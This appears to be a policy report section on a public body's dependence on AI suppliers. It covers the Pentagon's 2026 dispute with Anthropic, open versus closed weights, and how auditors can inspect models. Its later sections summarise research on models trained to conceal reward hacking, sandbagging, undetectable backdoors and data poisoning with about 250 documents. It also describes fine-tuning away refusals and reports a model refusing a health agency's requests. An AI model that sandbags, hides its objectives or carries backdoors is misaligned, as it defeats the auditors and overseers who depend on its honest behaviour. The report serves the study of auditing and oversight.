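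In the first scenario, the order covers only the newest models, as the real order did, and the office's software automatically uses the newest model. The office can switch to Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to check validation procedures and data rules before such a switch. If these checks take two days, the office loses about 200 hours. It could have avoided this loss by keeping the older model ready.

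A broader order covering everything the developer sells would make the differences between the forms of supply much larger. The table is based on the assumption that the office needs two days to check any replacement it can already buy under an existing contract.

| Form of supply | Working days without summaries | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's online service | Up to 12 | How quickly the office can buy and test another developer's model |
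| Closed model in a government cloud | 2 to 12 | Whether the cloud company also sells another developer's model |
| Closed weights on the office's machines | 0 to 12 | When the software key expires, and whether the order covers installed copies |
| Open-weight model, self-hosted | 0 | Whether the office's own staff can keep it running |
| Fully open model, self-hosted | 0 | The same; the training data and code make no difference in 18 days |

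Data centres inside the country do not help much with the second of these arrangements, because the order binds the developer wherever its model runs. A standby contract with another supplier would help a great deal. Tom's Hardware cites Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, as saying that American companies were hurrying after the June order to sign backup contracts with foreign firms that offer open-weight models.

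Twelve days without summaries would add 1,200 hours of work, a serious backlog that would delay some claimants' payments. But if the self-hosted model were slightly worse, so that caseworkers spent one extra minute on each file, it would add 1,250 hours over a year of 250 working days. An office that expects one short cut-off every few years might therefore reasonably prefer the better closed model and keep an open one in reserve.

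The calculation is less reassuring for a body that a foreign government has a reason to target. Nobody at the office could have known on 15 June that the order would last 18 days, and sanctions can last for years. At 100 hours a day, the office would lose 25,000 hours in a full year without summaries, although it would surely have found another supplier by then.

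## Limits on use: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also keep a model running but forbid certain uses of it. These limits might be a form of capture, or might stop a government from doing something it shouldn't. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, spent much of 2026 fighting Anthropic over two such limits. The lawsuits produced an unusually detailed record of what a supplier can and can't do to a military customer.

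### The contract and its two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

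The military terms of use were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these exclusions as a security problem at the time. After 18 months of vetting, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the exclusions were in force.

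In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for staff. The Pentagon now wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law was written before AI changed what surveillance could do.

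Suppose an agency can lawfully buy location records and read public posts, and wants profiles of 50,000 people who attended protests. If each profile takes an analyst two hours, the job takes 100,000 hours, or about 60 analysts working for a year. Few agencies would assign that many analysts to it. A model could do the work in days without any change in the law.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, he threatened to declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

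### The designations

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Formal letters dated 3 March followed, under two different statutes. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

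Civilian agencies had no part in the dispute, but they lost Claude too. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, the Treasury removed it within a week, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. They acted on the president's orders, and open weights would not have prevented this, because a president can just as easily order an agency to stop using a model it has downloaded.

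Michael's four-page memo is the government's whole written case for the designation. In it, he complains that Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law, grew hostile in the press, questioned the use of its technology during active operations and demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The last charge is the most serious. Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the exclusions. If so, a commander could have had to wait for a company's answer in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. The complaint about active operations came from one unnamed executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic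 did not object to that use.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. One designation rested on a procurement law that Congress first passed in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage, and that challenge went to Lin in California. The other rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and that challenge went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

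On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the California designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's actions looked to her like "classic First Amendment retaliation". The General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, restored Anthropic's models on 3 April. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during an armed conflict.

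Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, went further. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism, denied it a fair hearing before acting and misapplied the 2010 law. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin did not think an American company became an adversary by disagreeing about contract terms.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The 2018 Act refers to "any person" where the older law refers to an adversary, so a designation under the Act is easier to defend. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that Claude presented a risk the Act covers. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's holding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it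 considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. The two judges also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. They wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was a job for the president and the secretary.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk, which she evidently thought Anthropic did not meet. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

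On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling in California (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

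The two courts disagreed about the punishment, but neither held that the Pentagon had to accept Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose any AI supplier. So it could always legally avoid the limits by buying something else.

### Whether Anthropic could reach a deployed model

The argument for open weights rests on the assumption that a supplier that controls a model's weights can switch the model off or change it. Michael made the same assumption in his memo when he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

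The evidence in California did not support this. Neither side disputed that Anthropic's part in a military deployment ended when it handed over the model, and Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not then access, alter or shut down the model. A deployed model does not change on its own, and updating it means replacing it with a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Anthropic cannot see what military users type. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its exclusions, which were, in Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit".

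The government then backed away from the memo. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic, which might secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivering it. Any developer could do this, including one that publishes its weights.

The D.C. Circuit majority worried instead about the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes a case from 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix this, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. But the majority thought a similar refusal in wartime could be disastrous. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)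 quotes the judges' fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

Both accounts can be true. Anthropic could not turn off a model on a military network, but its training choices still affected what the model would do there. The arrangement already gave the Pentagon much of the protection against sudden withdrawal that a downloaded model would have offered. This makes Claude Gov more like a closed-weight model running on a customer's own machines than an ordinary government cloud service.

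An open source licence would have left no exclusions to negotiate, and open weights would have let the Pentagon's technicians train away any refusals that got in their way.

Like the police force's surveillance ban in the earlier example, the exclusions look more like a condition of sale than capture. They were in the terms from the beginning, and the Pentagon, which could buy elsewhere, wanted to change them. An army that needs many months to switch suppliers would be in a weak position if its current supplier tightened the terms in the meantime, but Anthropic did not do that, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

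### How long it took to leave

The move took about seven months. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September, shortly after that deadline, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *The U.S. has a new horse in the race* (Nusca, 2026) says that the Pentagon had reportedly stopped using Claude by early October, and that the delay was partly due to how deeply Claude was built into a platform from the data company Palantir.

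The Pentagon could not replace the model in its military systems in an afternoon during a conflict, even though the defence secretary demanded the change. Grogan's claim that a customer can replace its connection to a model that quickly may still be true of a simple chatbot.

Officials concluded that they had relied too heavily on one supplier. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX to deploy their AI on its classified networks, and it added Oracle the same day. Nvidia and Reflection develop open-weight models. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Michael calls it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and describes open source as a new effort for the department. Some of the companies had not yet settled the details of their contracts.

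Open models do not seem to have replaced Claude. Reflection had no model to offer in May and unveiled its first, Beam, on 5 October, when the move was nearly finished. In Reflection's own tests, Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that already had a successor. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that when Michael described the replacements in September, he praised OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, which the Pentagon gets from their developers as closed models. He also said that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because a different model might have fallen behind its rivals.

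Michael may have overstated how well the switch went. He said military users liked the new ChatGPT "a lot better", but one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was as productive as four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, which didn't let users build AI agents or connect it to their email. In late October, Toh and Mullins still thought it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement (*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026).

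They also argue that the military depends on its suppliers for more than the model. The Maven Smart System, which helps the military choose targets, was built with public money, but Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the armed forces. Palantir would still own and license Maven if the system ran an open-weight model.

### The case against a supplier's veto

Many people who dislike how the Pentagon treated Anthropic still agree that a company should not set the rules of war. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can pass a law on autonomous weapons, but citizens have no vote on Anthropic's terms of use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes this argument in the institute's response to Lin's ruling. He says a company may decline the government's business, but it can't become embedded in military systems and keep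 "a private veto over lawful operations".

Grogan's national security case for open weights rests on the same objection to a supplier's veto.

The argument depends heavily on the word "lawful". The executive's lawyers usually make the initial decision about what is lawful, and for classified work few outsiders see that decision. The protest example above might break no law. Congress could prohibit such uses, and a law would be a much better limit than a contract. But until Congress acts, removing the contractual limit leaves a gap in the protection against them.

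The argument also doesn't depend on open weights. The Pentagon removed the veto by signing with closed suppliers that accepted its terms, and Hegseth had told Amodei that the other suppliers "would never hold any veto power". For a military with that much buying power, open weights mainly protect against those suppliers changing their minds. A small country's defence ministry, which can't dictate terms to OpenAI, would gain more from them.

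### The case for keeping one

The record suggests that Anthropic's refusal was a weak safeguard against two dangerous government uses of AI, though on the opposing view it was one of the few that existed. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude, so it would have learned of a breach only by accident or from a leak. The Pentagon can also replace a supplier that withdraws. In 2018 Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting system, after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over the work.

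Refusing is also expensive. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Lin's ruling may encourage other companies to speak up, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling discourages them. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what could get them excluded.

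The Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to remove a surveillance exclusion, and when Anthropic refused, the dispute reached the newspapers and then the courts. With open weights, the public would have been less likely to learn what the Pentagon wanted, because an agency that downloads a model under an open source licence doesn't have to ask anyone. It could start profiling protesters without anyone outside the agency knowing. A legal duty to disclose such uses would make them public more reliably, and it would apply to every model.

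### Capture by the people in charge

The worst version of this worry is a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who want to seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI that can do those jobs removes the need for their cooperation. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly make their AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone could plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system, which raises the question of what audits can detect. Or a small group could have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's.

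Open weights make exclusive access less likely, because everyone has the same model, though this helps little if the strongest models stay closed. They also let outsiders examine the model for hidden loyalties. But they make the first route easier, for the same reason that they help the minister with the partisan chatbot.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid help with coups both in the documents that define how a model should behave and in the terms of service in government contracts. They also want governments to buy military AI from several providers and to make sure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. The Pentagon's 2026 policy follows their advice by using more suppliers than before, but rejects their advice on contract terms by insisting that suppliers can't forbid any lawful use.

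In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose building the remedy into the model, so that AI agents refuse to break the law even when ordered to, as an honest official would. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which will break the law to obey their principal. They consider henchmen especially dangerous in government, for much the same reason that Davidson and colleagues give.

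This answers the strongest complaint about Anthropic's exclusions, since public law would set the limits instead of a company. It would not have settled the dispute, because Anthropic objected to some uses that might have been legal.

### What survives fine-tuning

Both proposals rely at least partly on what a developer has trained a model to refuse. Suppose an interior ministry self-hosts an open-weight model that won't compile files on journalists without a warrant. A minister who wants the files can have a few technicians write several hundred examples in which the model complies, and train it on them. The model will probably then compile the files and remain just as good at everything else. Leaving the subject out of the training data, as developers can try to do with virology, won't work here because compiling a file on a journalist takes the same skills as summarising a benefits claim.

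The table compares this with the two closed arrangements. It assumes that the supplier doesn't want the model used this way.

| Protection | Supplier runs the model | Supplier hands over a fixed model, as with Claude Gov | Ministry holds open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Binding, and the supplier may detect a breach | Binding, but the supplier can't see a breach | None under an open source licence |
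| Trained refusals | The supplier decides whether to keep them | Stay until the supplier delivers a different model | The ministry's technicians can remove them |
| Filters and monitoring | The supplier can block a request | Claude Gov only records scores, which Anthropic can't see | Only what the ministry chooses to install |
| Laws on who may order what | Depend on courts and inspectors | Depend on courts and inspectors | Depend on courts and inspectors |

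The closed columns are less safe than they look. A trained refusal protects the journalists only while the supplier is willing to keep it, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows how a government might try to force the supplier to remove it. Users can also sometimes get around refusals with clever wording. And if a supplier's own leaders are the ones who want power, the danger is their control over the model.

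The law that binds officials and the rules about who commands the system remain in every column. O'Keefe and colleagues would have governments legally require their own AI agents to follow the law. For a self-hosted model, that duty would have to fall on the ministry, and someone outside the minister's control would have to enforce it. An inspector could, for instance, keep a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, which retraining would change, and check without warning that the ministry's machines are running the same file. Because the original weights are public, a court or an opposition party could also test the approved version for itself.

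Such checks would work only if the inspector could get into the building and the minister couldn't dismiss the inspector, and even then they would miss a second copy running elsewhere. A ministry overseen by good courts and inspectors can probably hold open weights safely. Under a government that is already dismantling those institutions, a supplier's refusal might be one of the last obstacles, and open weights would remove it.

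## What an audit can find with and without the weights

An inspector can check that a ministry is running the approved weights, but someone first has to find out what those weights do. Supporters of open weights often say that anyone can audit an open model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a benefit that outside researchers, regulators and civil society can compare a developer's claims with how the model behaves. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops open-weight models.

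Anyone can certainly try. What they find depends on what they are looking for and on what they have besides the weights.

### Three levels of access

Suppose an auditor suspects that the benefits office's summaries treat foreign claimants worse. The auditor could take 1,000 old case files, copy each one, changing only the claimant's name and nationality, and have the model summarise both versions. If the summaries leave out medical letters more often for the foreign versions, the suspicion was right. This is black-box testing, because the auditor only sends inputs and reads outputs. It works on a closed model too, if the supplier's terms allow it.

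*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. An auditor who tests the office's complete service also tests its filters and standing instructions, which aren't in the weights.

Rare behaviour is much harder to catch by testing a sample of files. If none of 1,000 test files produces a faulty summary, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. The office handles 75,000 files a year, so it could still produce up to about 225 faulty summaries annually. A backdoor is even harder to catch. If its trigger appears in one file in a million, a sample of 1,000 has about a one in a thousand chance of including it.

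*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. A model can receive too many different inputs to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because the reasons language models give tend not to match how they reached their answers.

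White-box access lets an auditor look for patterns in a model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it reads a file. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by matching their politics. If nobody can tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be doing this. An auditor could also check whether the activations of the office's model indicate a claimant's nationality, although a model whose activations do so doesn't necessarily act on it.

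With the weights, the auditor can also calculate how a small change in the input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. Fine-tuning the model can reveal knowledge or abilities that don't normally appear in its outputs.

Finally, the auditor may get the training data, the code and the developer's records, including its internal test results. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access, and it helps auditors trace a fault to its source. For instance, researchers who examined widely used public training datasets found child abuse material that others had overlooked.

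| Access | What the auditor can do | Example at the benefits office | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Compare summaries of paired files | Any customer whose terms allow testing |
| White-box | Study activations, search for failures, fine-tune | Check whether the model registers nationality | Anyone, if the weights are open; otherwise whoever the developer admits |
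| Training data and records | Trace faults to their source, repeat the training | Find out why the model understates an illness | Anyone, if the model is fully open; otherwise whoever the developer admits |

### Checking which version is running

An audit is of little use if the model has changed since. Anyone who holds the weights can check for changes with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. If the auditor publishes the hash of the model it tested, a court's expert can later compare it with the hash of the files on a public office's machines.

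The hash covers only the files, so someone could still change the summaries by editing the standing instructions. The auditor should record those instructions as well. If an office runs a compressed copy of the model to save memory, that copy also needs testing, since it is a different file and may behave differently.

An office that uses a model through an online service never sees the model's files. It can send the same 50 test cases every week and look for changes, but similar answers don't prove that the model is the same. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that users today can't check whether a reply came from the model the developer names, and that judging by the output is unreliable.

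Anthropic and several academic cryptographers have built a prototype, FlashProve, that could solve this. The supplier commits to a model in advance, then proves mathematically that this model wrote a given reply. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the proofs cost 70 to 95 times as much as running the model normally. If the office wanted proof for just three of its 300 summaries a day, its computing bill would nearly double. The proof shows only that the supplier used the model it committed to, so somebody would still have to audit that model.

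### Experiments with planted behaviour

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether people who don't know what it is can find it. In a 2025 study, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its training scored it, and trained the model to conceal this. Four teams with different access looked for the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to show how much the weights helped, as opposed to the training data or the teams' skill.

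In *AuditBench*, a much bigger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of an open-weight Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered every user or invented citations. Others quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a government worried about capture would want to detect. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training, one more effective than the other, to stop the models from admitting to it.

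Another AI model then acted as the auditor. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model under investigation, and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. It audited every model 16 times with each tool.

An auditor using conversation alone succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools were all black-box tools, with success rates between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and one had the audited model continue a piece of text instead of answering a question. White-box tools did worse. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models given the more effective training against confessing, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Across all tools, the auditor succeeded only 22.2% of the time on the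 hardest models.

These results weaken the case for open weights, but less than they might seem to. Anyone with the weights can make the model continue a raw text, but an auditor can't do this through an online service that accepts only ordinary chat messages. In practice, some of the best "black-box" tools may therefore need the weights or the supplier's cooperation.

The AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also fairly weak and often used its tools badly. It never tried the basic version of the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A better auditor might get more out of the white-box tools. For one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in one audit out of 16 through conversation alone and in eight with a tool that reads activations. Even there, it found the behaviour in 15 with the best black-box tools.

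*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task for human auditors, detecting sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do, for example by failing a test it could pass. One team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and gave the three harmless ones odd habits to make them look suspicious. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models, and could both question the models and study their activations.

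The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, which was still worse than chance.

With the weights, the auditors could train a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the relevant test, which restored its full performance every time. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was easier to remove sandbagging than to tell which models were doing it. Removing it may be enough for an office that just wants good summaries, but it wouldn't satisfy a court that had to decide whether a supplier had cheated.

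The contest had only two sandbaggers and one team of auditors, so its scores are weak evidence of how often audits fail in general. But it does show that auditors with the weights, specialist skills and several weeks' worth of working hours can get most of their answers wrong when someone is trying to fool them.

### Backdoors that no audit could find

Some backdoors may be undetectable even in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few trivial details, such as the last digits of the amount. To everyone else, the model looks exactly like one from an honest firm.

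The researchers prove that this is possible in two settings. If the bank has only black-box access, the firm can put such a backdoor into any model, and no one with realistic computing power could find even one input on which the tampered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does.

The other setting is more alarming for supporters of open weights, because the bank has the weights and the training data and still can't detect the firm's cheating. The firm follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers the method uses. But this proof covers only two simple kinds of model, neither of which resembles the one that summarises case files. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Cryptographers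 generally believe this, and some newer forms of encryption rely on closely related problems.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later extended the result to language models, but only if the developer's normal process ends by scrambling the model with a very powerful cryptographic technique. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe this as far from practical in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

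Bogdanov and colleagues' own proof covers a large class of deep networks, and even unlimited computing power would hardly help an auditor tell a tampered model from an honest one. However, the proof requires the network's first layer to consist of fixed random numbers and places restrictions on the other layers. The backdoor is also limited. Whoever holds the key can make two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which could help someone evade a detection system but is much less than control over what a summary leaves out. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them in one of the 2022 designs, where a person without the key could fool the model more effectively than the person who had it.

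So no audit can guarantee that a model has no backdoor, but the theorems still give an auditor a reason to want the weights. Any model could contain a backdoor that an auditor without the weights cannot find. The proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden even from an auditor who has the weights apply only to special kinds of model, and according to the 2024 paper, it is unlikely that anyone could extend them to every training method.

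### Poisoned data and retraining

People outside the developer could also plant a backdoor, because much training text comes from the public web, where strangers can add to it. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the text, which would be impractical for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, meant to plant a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest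 models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Gibberish is easy to notice, and a model with 13 billion parameters is much smaller than Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion. An attacker who wanted summaries to omit certain facts might need more documents, or might fail. But the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other experiments, where one backdoor switched the model from English to German and another made it comply with harmful requests.

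The finding applies to open and closed models, since developers train both on the web. It is a reason to audit even models from trustworthy developers.

A cautious office might download a model and retrain it until it behaves well, which developers call realigning it. *Project Greenhouse* warns that this doesn't prove every backdoor is gone, and there is good evidence for the warning. Retraining mainly affects behaviour on the kinds of example the office includes, and an office that doesn't know the trigger can't include it. In the sandbagging contest, training a model on tasks where it was already doing its best did not stop it underperforming on the others. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the backdoor weakened only slowly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some of their backdoors survive further training intact.

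After retraining, the office would presumably test the model again. A model with a surviving backdoor would pass as easily as one that never had a backdoor, so passing would be weak evidence that retraining had removed it.

### Why training data helps

A fully open model also lets an auditor search the training data for a phrase they suspect is a trigger. Without a suspected phrase, the search is nearly hopeless. For the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, the 250 poisoned documents were mixed into text equivalent to about 155 million documents of the same length.

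The auditor can also repeat the training, which Tse and colleagues acknowledge is impossible with the weights alone. This would defeat the dishonest firm in the loan example. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers for training, or that several parties could generate them together. An auditor who uses their own random numbers to retrain a fully open model gets a version without that kind of backdoor, although poisoned data would poison the new version too.

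Few public bodies could afford to do this with a large language model, even one as open as Apertus. Smaller tools are more realistic. *Project Greenhouse* built a model that ranks search results by relevance, and ran most of its experiments on a handful of graphics chips. By its standard, a ministry that fine-tunes a Llama model and publishes its own training examples still doesn't have a fully open model, because Meta has not published the original model's training data.

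### Access without publication

An audit needs access to the weights, but a developer could give auditors that access without releasing the weights to everyone. This is a serious problem for the claim that public bodies need open models to audit them. Casper and colleagues themselves propose several ways to give auditors private access. Auditors could run their own analyses on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. Or they could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities, and be bound by confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

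In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI started to admit outside assessors on roughly these lines. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators should see the information and publish their conclusions. The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic has no veto over those conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

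In November METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. Over eleven weeks, METR staff did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, interviewed employees about 15 times and examined internal data, without taking payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the evidence behind the estimate.

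METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

OpenAI chose four assessors, Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and the research company Goodfire, and gave them narrower assignments. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on OpenAI's premises spent reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in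 publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with a flat no, and argues that METR has too few staff, that its people have close social ties to the companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has itself disclosed the social ties. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* is more hopeful and recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising the alarm.

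Assessors embedded at the developer can see things that downloading the weights would not reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A ministry with open weights has only the finished model, so it doesn't know what happened during training or how well the developer supervises its own systems.

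But the assessors' announced assignments are about deceptive models, developers' safety practices and the pace of AI progress, not the questions a benefits office would ask. Nobody has asked them to find out, for example, whether a summary is more likely to leave out a medical letter when the claimant is foreign. With open weights, a claimants' lawyer or an opposition party can investigate that without anyone's permission, and a sceptic can repeat the work. Researchers already test Chinese models for political bias in this way.

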